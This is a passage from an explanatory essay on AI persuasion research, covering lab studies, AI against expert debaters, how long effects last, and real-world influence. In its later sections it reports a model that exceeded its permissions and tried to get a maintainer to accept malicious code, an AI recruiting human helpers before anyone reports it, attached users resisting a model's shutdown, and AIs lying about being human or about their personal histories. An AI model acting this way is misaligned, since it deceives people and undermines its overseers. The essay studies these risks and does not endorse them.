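Model size is only a proxy for capability. Developers can make a model more capable without making it bigger, and the newer GPT-4o may well have been better at many things besides persuasion. So persuasion could be more strongly linked to capability than to size.

Dementaviciute and colleagues measured capability directly. They ran nine published persuasion tests on 15 models, from a small Llama model to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both released in 2026. They also gave every model one exam in knowledge and reasoning and another in following instructions, and averaged the results into a capability score. The table shows how closely the models' ranking on each persuasion test matched their ranking by capability. It leaves out one test that gave unreliable results.

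| What the AI has to do | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Talk a listener into a debatable opinion | 0.90 |
| Write a justification for an argument | 0.65 |
| Persuade someone to eat less meat | 0.63 |
| Rewrite a text to make it more persuasive | 0.58 |
| Get a listener to say a codeword without noticing | 0.58 |
| Talk a reluctant listener into a harmless request | 0.50 |
| Play a con artist asking for money | −0.04 |
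| Convince a listener of something untrue | −0.57 |

More capable models did better at honest persuasion, but not at acting as con artists or arguing for falsehoods, mainly because they often refused. Claude Fable 5.1 refused nearly every con-artist task. When GPT-5.6 Sol was asked to argue for a falsehood, it corrected the falsehood instead 64% of the time. When it did argue as asked, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the typical model. It may have declined the hardest cases, which would inflate its success rate, but its low overall score clearly came from unwillingness rather than inability, and it would be very capable of deceiving people if someone removed that unwillingness.

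An important weakness of these results is that the listeners were mostly language models too. An argument that persuades GPT-4.1-mini, the usual listener, may not persuade a person. The average correlation between the tests was also only 0.25, which is little evidence of a general persuasive ability comparable to *g* in people. Among the five most advanced models, the average correlation was zero, so the tests can't show which of the best models is the most persuasive.

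Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, also found that stronger models persuaded simulated listeners better. They used Bayesian persuasion, a theory from economics in which a speaker chooses what to reveal to a perfectly rational listener. A message may raise or lower the listener's belief, but the average across all the messages the speaker might send must equal the listener's starting belief.

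This puts a hard limit on persuasion. Suppose 30% of a dealer's used cars are sound, and a customer will buy a car only if it has at least a 50% chance of being sound. Without more information, the customer never buys. If the dealer identifies the sound cars, the customer buys only those, or 30% of the total. The dealer can do better with an inspection that passes every sound car and three in seven of the bad ones. Then 60% of the cars pass, half of them sound, and the customer buys every car that passes. No inspection can raise sales above 60%, because the maximum is the customer's starting belief that a car is sound divided by the belief needed to buy it, or 0.3 ÷ 0.5.

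A far more intelligent dealer would do no better with that customer. Real customers are easier to persuade, because they don't know exactly how the dealer decides which cars pass, and they make mistakes. A more intelligent persuader could exploit both, so the theory's limit on what intelligence can achieve is much tighter for ideal listeners than for real people.

### Training a model to persuade

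Developers can also improve persuasion directly through post-training, the further training that shapes a model's behavior after it has learned from text. Hackenburg and colleagues tried two methods in their 2025 experiments. In one, they trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, which made no reliable difference. In the other, they trained a separate model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind the most. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the separate model selected the one it predicted would be most persuasive.

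That second method added 2.3 percentage points to the open models' persuasive effect. It raised a small Llama model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which had around 50 times the training compute. The method added only 0.6 points for commercial models, perhaps because their drafts were so similar that choosing among them made little difference.

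A smaller experiment had nearly the opposite result. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, showed 835 Americans texts on ten political questions, most of them written by versions of a small Llama model. The researchers had first trained the model on conspiracy websites so that it wouldn't refuse to write persuasively. Training it to imitate persuasive arguments then increased its texts' effect on readers by 0.3 standard deviations. If shifts in opinion follow a bell curve, a reader of the improved texts would shift further than a reader of the earlier ones about 58% of the time. Further training to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments added nothing, and GPT-4's texts worked no better than neutral ones.

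The two studies used different data, and participants in one held conversations while those in the other only read. Both found that training can make a small model more persuasive, but they differ on which method to use. Cheng and You used trial and error to make a three-billion-parameter model about as persuasive as much larger ones, though again only with simulated listeners.

These findings partly support the sceptics, because developers can make a model more persuasive without making it more generally intelligent. But they also make Altman's forecast more plausible, because a developer who wants a very persuasive AI doesn't have to build a superintelligence first.

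A model's instructions also affect how persuasive it is. The 2025 experiments compared eight persuasion strategies, including a basic prompt that only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. Providing facts and evidence worked best, raising the effect from 8.3 pp with the basic prompt to 10.6 pp. Two methods that psychologists had recommended for human persuaders did worse than the basic prompt: moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic listening and personal stories.

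| Change | Gain in persuasion |
|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute | 1.6 pp |
| GPT-4o's newer post-training | 3.5 pp |
| Picking the best of many drafts, open models | 2.3 pp |
| Picking the best of many drafts, commercial models | 0.6 pp |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 pp |
| Giving the model personal information about the listener | 0.4 pp |

The last row counts against the idea of an AI that combines the strengths of many persuaders. However, the models had only the participant's opinion, the reasons for it and a few facts such as age and party. An assistant that had helped someone for years would have far more information about them.

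### More facts, more mistakes

The changes that made a model more persuasive mostly also led it to make more factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 percentage points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all conditions, and 75% among the commercial models.

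The combination of model, training and instructions estimated to be the most persuasive moved opinions by 15.9 percentage points, and by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed at the start. It made 22 claims per conversation, compared with an average of about six, but around 30% of its claims were inaccurate, nearly twice the usual share. Accuracy also fell when models were told to use facts and evidence. With that instruction, the newer GPT-4o's share of accurate claims dropped from 78% to 62%.

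The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but didn't persuade more people. A model that tries to produce as many facts as possible probably runs out of good ones and starts getting things wrong. Better fact-checking might solve this problem for an honest persuader, but a dishonest one may not care, because listeners apparently don't notice the errors.

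### AI against human experts

Early comparisons usually found AI and humans about equally persuasive. In 2024, Anthropic found that Claude 3 wrote arguments about as persuasive as people's, according to Linch. A 2025 meta-analysis of seven studies also found AI and humans roughly equal. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, explains that results varied widely across the studies, mostly because they used different models and topics, and some tested live conversations while others tested single messages.

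The human opponents in such studies were often ordinary online workers. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) looked for much stronger ones in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026. They tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were chatting with a person or an AI.

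To find talented amateurs, the researchers held a four-round tournament for 1,154 online workers and kept roughly the top tenth. They also hired 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues by vote and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers. The best performers among the tournament winners, debaters and canvassers could win up to £1,000.

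| Human persuaders | Number | Change in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |

The first four rows compare each group with the AI's average across three experiments. The last row compares the coached debaters only with the AI in their own experiment. Measured that way, the AI led the debaters by 6.0 percentage points before the coaching.

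The AI was more persuasive than people on all ten issues. Of the participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of people.

No individual person was reliably better than the AI either. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the skill of 275 people and found that the best, a coached debater, moved opinions by 9.9 pp, 4 pp less than the AI. They couldn't detect any difference in skill among the elite debaters before coaching. Each debater had only about 18 scored conversations, so real differences may have gone undetected, but they can't have been very large.

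This finding shows that the best humans were not close to the limit of persuasion, at least in typed arguments with strangers about policy. It also suggests that human persuasive skill covers only a narrow part of the possible range. It doesn't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which is about persuading people to act against their own interests, whereas people give up nothing by changing their minds about a policy.

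Laboratory experiments may also understate how persuasive a model can be when it ignores the rules. Linch describes two tests of GPT-4o that used the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, where people invite others to change their minds. In OpenAI's test, paid raters placed the model's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human arguments. Researchers in Zurich secretly posted its replies on the live forum, where it reached the 98th percentile for changing minds.

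Those figures measure different things, and in the live test the AI often lied. It invented personal histories to suit its arguments, posing, for example, as a rape victim and as a counsellor who specialised in abuse.

### Making the AI slow down

In the first experiment, the debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply. The AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. Hackenburg and colleagues tested how much these differences mattered in their second experiment.

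Forty-three of the debaters first trained to become more persuasive. Over two four-hour sessions, they practised against the AI, saw which of their own conversations had worked, and looked up what the AI would have said at any point in them. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 54% more checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by about 1 percentage point, which could easily have been chance.

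The researchers then limited a version of the AI to about the debaters' message length and speed. This made it 4.2 percentage points less persuasive, and it tied with the coached debaters. The margin of error was about 1.7 points either way, so neither side can have been far ahead.

The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less from it. Their ratings of how well it understood them also fell, but about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. The share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had made things up.

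The number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Judging by the coaching figures, the coached debaters made only about five claims per conversation, yet they did as well as an AI that made 12. So the debaters either chose better claims or had some other advantage, such as understanding the listener better. The experiment also changed length and speed together, so it doesn't show which mattered more.

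The chat rules kept the humans from secretly using AI, but also slowed them down. They couldn't paste in prepared text or type while they waited for an answer. A real campaigner could send a prepared paragraph in seconds, which might reduce the AI's lead.

### Does speed count as intelligence?

The AI needed intelligence to win, as well as the ability to write a lot of text quickly. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message that the same model had written in advance. In a conversation, a persuader can answer objections. Answering a particular person with dozens of relevant claims requires understanding what that person said and knowing a great deal about the subject, such as rail nationalisation.

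The result fits Bostrom's idea of a speed superintelligence fairly well. A debater with a good library and an hour for each reply could probably write something much like the AI's messages. At human speed, the AI was about as good as elite debaters, and the experiment doesn't show that it had better arguments than any human could think of.

If the AI's advantage comes from speed, it is soon limited by how fast people can read. Six replies of 294 words come to nearly 1,800 words, which take more than seven minutes to read at an ordinary pace. The AI already answers in under a second, so a faster one would save the person almost no time. If it wrote twice as much, the person would need about a quarter of an hour to read it.

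Each extra claim also seems to persuade less as the number of claims grows. The full-speed AI made 25 more claims than the slow one and gained 4.2 pp, or about 0.17 pp per claim, compared with 0.3 pp in the 2025 experiments, where conversations usually contained far fewer claims. If that pattern holds, AI can't become much more persuasive just by saying more. Further gains would have to come from choosing better claims or presenting them better, and greater intelligence might help with both. A good test would be to make models of very different ability write at human speed and see whether the more capable ones persuaded people more.

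### Getting people to act

Changing what people think doesn't necessarily change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies in which AI models asked 14,779 British adults to support eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to another website and give their name and email address. A conversation with the AI made them 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in one study and 19.7 in the other.

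The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most petition signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.05. In the second study, giving people facts about the issue was the best strategy for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. It raised the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a prompt that combined all the strategies. The AI mostly changed the opinions of people who had disagreed with the petition, while the additional signatures came mostly from people who already supported it.

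So throughput explains the AI's lead in changing opinions better than it explains the AI's lead in getting people to act, which was also large. In the last of the expert experiments, 18 canvassers competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for Save the Children, a charity their firm had collected for from 2016 to 2023. Participants had a £1 bonus and could give away any part of it. Compared with a conversation about something unrelated, the canvassers raised about 7p more per person and the AI raised about 21p more.

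The AI therefore raised more than three times as much as the canvassers, though the exact ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' 7p could have been anything from 2p to 12p. Linch objects that we may not learn much about ordinary donations from such tiny sums. The canvassers also had to type, though they normally talk to people. And since the researchers slowed the AI down only in the experiment on opinions, we don't know whether it would still have raised more at human speed.

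### How long the effects last

Most of the change in opinion wore off. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants in the expert experiments, and 2,782 of them re-rated the policies they had discussed, typically ten months earlier. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 pp. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 pp, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

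The persuasive effect seems to fade quickly at first and then much more slowly. In the 2025 experiments, about 40% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. At that rate, only about 0.01% would have remained after ten months, but about 15% did in the later study, which used different models and issues. Most people apparently return to their old view within weeks, while a few change their minds for much longer.

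All these figures come from one or a few conversations with a stranger, whereas many people use the same AI system every day. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens over several conversations. Participants answered tricky questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser and could change their answers. Some had an AI that always argued for the right answer, and others an AI that always argued for the wrong one.

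When participants found out the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable AI 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the AI that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that was always right did no better. Trust generally started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. In a separate experiment with feedback, participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time.

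People corrected their mistakes once they could check the answer, as they did with vos Savant's puzzle. Someone who takes an AI's advice about immigration policy may never be able to check whether it was right.

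## Does persuasive skill turn into influence outside experiments?

AI can persuade people in experiments, but it has so far had little visible effect on politics or public opinion. Researchers pay participants to listen, whereas hardly anyone outside experiments chooses to discuss politics with a persuasive AI. This is reassuring about mass persuasion, but less so about an AI that needs to persuade only a few people, or one that someone already trusts.

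### What campaigns achieve

Human persuaders also struggle outside the laboratory. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 40 field experiments in which American campaigns typically phoned, visited or wrote to randomly chosen voters and left others alone. They then added nine experiments of their own. Their best estimate was that this contact had no effect on which candidate people chose in general elections.

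They found two exceptions. Contacting voters long before an election could change their preferences, but the effect faded before they voted. Campaigns also had some success when a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the campaign spent heavily on finding persuadable voters.

Television advertising does little better. During the 2016 presidential race, Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck ran 59 experiments on 34,000 people, showing political adverts to some of them. An advert moved a candidate's rating by an average of 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and the effect varied little with who had made the advert, what it said or who watched it. Lack of attention can't explain this result, because the researchers showed people the adverts.

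Professionals with enormous budgets achieve very little in general elections, where most voters already know which party they prefer. But adverts can't answer voters' questions, and Tadepalli cites an experiment before recent American, Canadian and Polish elections in which conversations with an AI moved voters several times as much as typical political adverts do. So the small effect of adverts is a poor guide to how much a conversation can persuade someone who agrees to have one.

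### Are people hard to fool?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that mass persuasion mostly fails because people are good at protecting themselves. They compare a claim with what they already believe, look for good arguments, and consider whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning. He reasons that if listeners had regularly believed things that harmed them, they would have evolved to stop listening.

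Mercier adds that people who accept strange claims often do little about them. In 2016 many Americans said they believed a Washington pizzeria was involved in child abuse. One man went there with a rifle to investigate, but almost none of the others acted as if they really thought children were in danger.

Most cults are bad at recruiting, so they are a weaker counterexample than they seem. The sociologist Eileen Barker studied the Unification Church, whose members the press called Moonies, in Britain around 1980. About nine in ten people who attended its workshops didn't join, and most who did left within a couple of years.

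Fraud is harder to dismiss as evidence that persuasion works outside experiments. Americans reported losing $1.14 billion in 2023 to romance scams, in which a stranger pretends to fall in love with the victim, according to the Federal Trade Commission. The agency received about 64,000 reports, or roughly one for every 5,000 people in the country. Mercier could say that very few people were fooled that year, though many victims never report what happened. His critics could answer that fraudsters still make a lot of money from the few they fool.

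Mercier's evolutionary argument also fits less well where speakers can escape the consequences of lying. Our ancestors mostly listened to people they would meet again, who would suffer if they were caught lying. A fraudster with a false name avoids that penalty, and so would an AI that could open a new account.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested how well people resist an AI that argues for a falsehood. They had 3,996 Americans each discuss with an AI a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about. The researchers told the AI to argue for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. The AI changed people's beliefs substantially in both directions. People who talked to the AI that promoted the conspiracy rated it as more informative and reported more trust in AI afterwards.

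This counts against Mercier's view that people can usually tell good arguments from bad ones, although a later correction reversed the effect. When participants wrote mock social media posts, the AI that argued against conspiracies had a large effect on what they wrote, while the one that promoted them had little. That fits Mercier's other claim, that people can adopt a false belief without doing much about it.

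### The people who never start talking

An AI can persuade people in conversation only if they agree to talk to it. Yale researchers offered Facebook users a dollar to discuss politics with an AI, according to an August 2026 news feature in *Science*. The adverts reached 8,000 people, and 73 of them had at least two exchanges with the AI, according to Huxiu's account of the feature, *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026).

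We can estimate what this does to a persuader's influence by multiplying:

share persuaded = share who start talking × share of those whom the conversation persuades

Only 0.9% of the Facebook users started talking. Suppose a conversation changes the position of 21% of the people who have one, which is about the best result in a recent experiment. The AI would persuade about 0.2% of its audience, or 15 people out of 8,000. An AI twice as persuasive would persuade 30. One that was no more persuasive but got a tenth of the audience to talk would persuade 168.

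Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, call the two steps "receive" and "accept". They concluded that ordinary campaign methods were much easier to scale up than chatbots, so chatbots probably didn't yet threaten democracy much. They expected the risk to grow as more people used chatbots.

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), Felix Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, focuses on attention. He calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and thinks it is harder to get someone's attention or change a view they already hold. He reports Chen and colleagues' estimate that an AI persuades a voter for $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving would be useful to a campaign, but only while it could still find people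 willing to chat with the AI.

The petition experiments support the same conclusion. *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that talking to an AI raised the share of people who signed from about 21% to about 40%. Eight quite different strategies all worked, so Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main bottleneck may be getting people to engage rather than finding the right technique. In these experiments, the researchers got people to engage by paying them.

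Once a conversation begins, being a machine may be an advantage. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less, and it persuaded them more. They apparently saw little point in trying to change a machine's mind. Few people care much about when to exercise, though, so the result may not hold for subjects they feel strongly about.

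### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

Many people already talk to an AI every day, so a company that wanted to influence them wouldn't need to buy their attention. It could have the AI slip the company's opinions into ordinary conversations. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the psychologist Jacob Teeny gives the example of a chatbot that, when asked for help with dinner, mentions that the dish is a particular politician's favourite.

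Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this idea in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built an assistant with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and gave American voters four weeks to get used to it. Then they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant covertly argued against each person's opinion on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the subject came up naturally and at most once per session. The other two groups used an unmodified assistant, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

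The eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, with a margin of error from about zero to 0.069. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, these effects would equal shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

| Form of persuasion | How people came to receive it | Average shift on a five-point scale |
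|---|---|---|
| Political adverts (Coppock and colleagues) | Researchers showed them an advert | 0.05 |
| Eight weeks of quiet AI persuasion (Velez and colleagues) | It came up while they used an assistant | 0.05 |
| One open conversation with an AI (Velez and colleagues) | Researchers asked them to have it | 0.49 |

The adverts were about candidates and the AI was arguing about a policy, so the comparison is rough.

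Velez and colleagues blame a shortage of opportunities. They chose basic income because it is relevant to jobs, money and AI, and they paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, but after five weeks only a third of the people in the quiet group had seen the subject mentioned. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. By the end, 60% had seen it mentioned at least once. Including those who never did, people whose assistant argued for basic income averaged 3.0 conversations that mentioned it, and people whose assistant argued against it averaged 1.8.

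But lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. If the assistant had no effect on people who never saw a mention, it moved the remaining 60% by an average of 0.034 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.057 standard deviations. That is still less than a sixth of the effect of one open conversation. A passing remark is presumably much less persuasive than ten minutes of argument.

Timing also favoured the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, while some people in the quiet group had read their last remark about basic income weeks earlier. If the open conversation's effect had faded to 40% of its initial size within a month, as GPT-4o's did in an earlier experiment, it would have been about 0.14, still more than twice 0.057.

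An effect of 1 percentage point could matter in a close election. In 2016 Donald Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by less than a point each. But the real effect in this experiment could easily have been zero, and people's views on basic income are probably easier to change than their choice of president. A company would also have to keep its efforts secret. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated topics such as baseball, and users noticed quickly.

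Subtle persuasion may work better when people are already asking for advice. Huxiu describes another experiment from the Science feature, in which an AI subtly recommended one of two books and 68% of people chose it. Since about half would have chosen that book anyway, the AI changed the decision of roughly 18 people in 100. People who ask which book to read or which phone to buy have no firm opinion to defend and are about to act on the answer.

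### Elections and influence campaigns

Tadepalli argues that persuasion in experiments has not turned into persuasion outside them. He asks where the results are if campaigns and intelligence agencies all have access to a superhuman persuader. He looks first at the American midterm elections of November 2026.

Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts. Republicans spent about 90% of that money and lost badly. Polls also underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. If Republican adverts had caused a late swing, the polls should have underestimated Republicans instead.

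This is weak evidence about how well AI persuades. Coppock and colleagues' results suggest that an advert would have little effect whether a person or an AI made it. Polls also miss for other reasons, such as wrong guesses about who will vote. If AI had moved half a percent of voters, a four-point polling error would have hidden the effect.

Text messages are a better test, because some campaigns used chatbots that could reply. In one campaign, only 1.7% of the voters contacted answered, and between 10% and 20% of those kept texting for an hour or more. Out of 100,000 voters, that would be 1,700 replies and between 170 and 340 long conversations. Tadepalli considers this far from powerful, which is true if the goal is to win elections. But an hour is a long time to spend texting a political campaign, and a chatbot can hold hundreds of these conversations at once.

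Foreign influence campaigns have done no better. In OpenAI's first report on groups that used its models for propaganda, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads. Many replied to their own posts because nobody else did. The report is from 2024 and covers much weaker models, but better writing wouldn't have helped much if nobody was reading it.

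### How good is AI at persuasion in practice?

Linch rates AI between the median person and the median professional at persuasion, mainly because of this lack of visible effects. In December 2026, Linch rated AI between a professional and the best humans in laboratory conversations, but still between an ordinary person and a professional in the real world.

Linch also compares how quickly employers have adopted AI for different jobs. Software companies adopted it very quickly once it could do much of their work. Employers have adopted it for jobs that involve a lot of persuasion only about as fast as for other office jobs, which suggests that AI isn't yet replacing good salespeople or fundraisers. This is better evidence than an election result, since a charity that could triple its donations would have a strong reason to switch. But the experiment in which AI beat professional fundraisers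 was only a few months old, and it involved donations of up to £1. A charity might also worry about its reputation.

The two ratings are compatible, because Linch defines persuasion broadly to include attracting attention and building relationships, which experiments usually leave out. A good con artist first has to get a stranger talking, and it seems reasonable to count that as part of the skill. If we do, current AI looks less impressive, but a more intelligent system would also have more room to improve.

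People already go to some places looking for an argument. One is the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, where the Zurich researchers secretly posted an AI's replies. The AI did extremely well at persuading real, unpaid users, and it didn't have to attract their attention first.

### Persuading only a few people

An AI that needs only a handful of helpers could be dangerous even if it failed to persuade the public. *Risks from AI persuasion* guesses that only about a quarter of the scenarios in which misaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe involve much persuasion of whole societies, but that almost all involve some deception. If that is roughly right, we can infer little about most of these scenarios from weak persuasive effects in elections.

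The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows that persuading the public is a different task from winning a few devoted followers. In 1990 it ran 25 candidates for parliament, and all of them lost. But its members included trained scientists, who learned to make the nerve gas sarin. In 1995 a small number of devoted followers released it on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people.

Needing only a few people doesn't help much if the others raise the alarm. Suppose an AI asks one person after another to help it break a rule. Each has a probability *p* of agreeing, a probability *q* of reporting the attempt, and otherwise just ignores it. If one report ends the attempt, then

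chance that someone helps before anyone reports it = *p* / (*p* + *q*)

If one person in 1,000 would help an AI and ten in 1,000 would report it, the AI has about a 9% chance of finding a helper before someone reports it, however many people it can contact. If greater skill doubled the number of helpers and halved the number of reports, that chance would rise to about 29%. A romance fraudster can ignore this problem because a report from one target rarely stops a message to the next, but an AI that its developers are watching may get only one attempt.

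Organisations can also require several people to agree. If three people must approve a request independently, and each has a 5% chance of giving in, all three will give in on average once in 8,000 attempts. But an AI might make their decisions depend on one another. Linch counts changing what people expect others to do as persuasion, for example convincing each general that all the others support a coup. A general who fears being the only one left out may join even without much wanting the coup.

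Similar attempts have begun. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body behind many of the persuasion experiments, reviewed two years of its research in *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* The review mentions state-linked groups that used AI to create false identities and get hired as IT workers by Western companies. It also describes an incident that summer in which a model went beyond what it was allowed to do while trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge. Among other tactics, it tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

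The IT workers had to convince only an employer, and the model only one maintainer. These cases show that people and models already use AI to convince others. They don't show that AI does this better than a human fraudster, and the IT workers had human organisers.

Human attackers have succeeded with a similar plan. Starting in 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to XZ Utils, a free compression program that many Linux systems use. Over about two years, Jia Tan gained the maintainer's trust and became a maintainer too, while other accounts, probably fake, complained that the project was moving too slowly. In early 2024, Jia Tan added a backdoor. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found it within weeks because logging in to a test system took about half a second longer than it should have.

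Patience and competent programming helped Jia Tan more than eloquence did. An AI could be very patient and good at programming, and could run the same scheme against hundreds of projects at once. But Freund found the backdoor without ever doubting Jia Tan's sincerity, so a technical check can stop a persuader who has fooled everyone.

Influence also depends on what the persuaded person is able to do. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, became convinced that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. He tried to get it a lawyer and published his conversations with it. Google disagreed and fired him. LaMDA was far weaker than today's models and still persuaded someone inside a leading AI company, but he had no authority to change how the company treated it.

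### Long relationships

Most experiments last minutes, while a friendship or a romance scam can last months. In the closest test so far, the eight-week experiment, Velez and colleagues found no clear sign that the effect grew from week to week. Participants' average trust in the assistant rose only slightly during the first month, from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5. But they were using it for tasks such as planning trips, and it did not try to befriend them.

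In AISI research reported in Gausen's *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, people who used AI companions over time wanted more of their company but enjoyed it less. People became most attached to AI whose relationship-seeking behavior was moderate rather than very strong. Emotional conversations with the AI had no lasting benefit for their mental health or social lives.

People who are attached to an AI already pay attention to it, though they may not do what it says, just as many people love a relative whose political advice they ignore. Some attached users have also acted in a model's favour without being asked. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and the company brought it back for paying customers within days. Such users might be useful to an AI trying to avoid being switched off.

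An attached user may not realise that the friend is a machine. Faisal reports an AISI test in which Claude Opus 4.6 normally admitted to being an AI nearly 90% of the time. A single added instruction never to admit it, which a fraudster could also write, reduced that to under 5%.

Researchers can't ethically test the most worrying version, in which an AI befriends someone for a year and then asks for something harmful. Without such experiments, they can't rule out that the AI would succeed. But it might fail, because many people end a friendship when a friend asks for money.

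### What would change the picture?

Some observations would count much more than another election or another paid survey.

| Question | Evidence that skill is becoming influence | Evidence that it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Do persuasion businesses switch to AI? | Charities and sales firms replace good staff because AI brings in more money | They have had good models for years and still prefer people |
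| Do unpaid people keep listening? | Effects grow over months of ordinary use | Longer field experiments keep finding effects close to zero |
| Can AI win over people in key positions? | In realistic security tests, better models get more staff to break rules | Trained staff resist new models as well as old ones |
| Does attachment lead to action? | Users take real risks because an AI companion asked them to | Users stay attached but refuse costly requests |

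Security tests, in which someone tries to trick a company's employees, matter most for catastrophic scenarios. Companies already hire people to run these tests, so they could also run them with AI and compare the results. The tests would have to include the safeguards a real attacker would face, such as needing a second signature, because those may matter more than whether any one employee is gullible.

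A lack of known cases is harder to interpret, because if an AI secretly persuaded someone, neither of them might tell anybody. But if we treated a lack of known cases as a sign of success, no evidence could count against the worry that AI is secretly persuading people. Fraud is easier to detect because victims eventually notice that their money is gone. If AI became much better than people at persuading individuals, fraud losses would probably be among the first figures to rise, although they would also rise if AI only made ordinary fraud cheaper.
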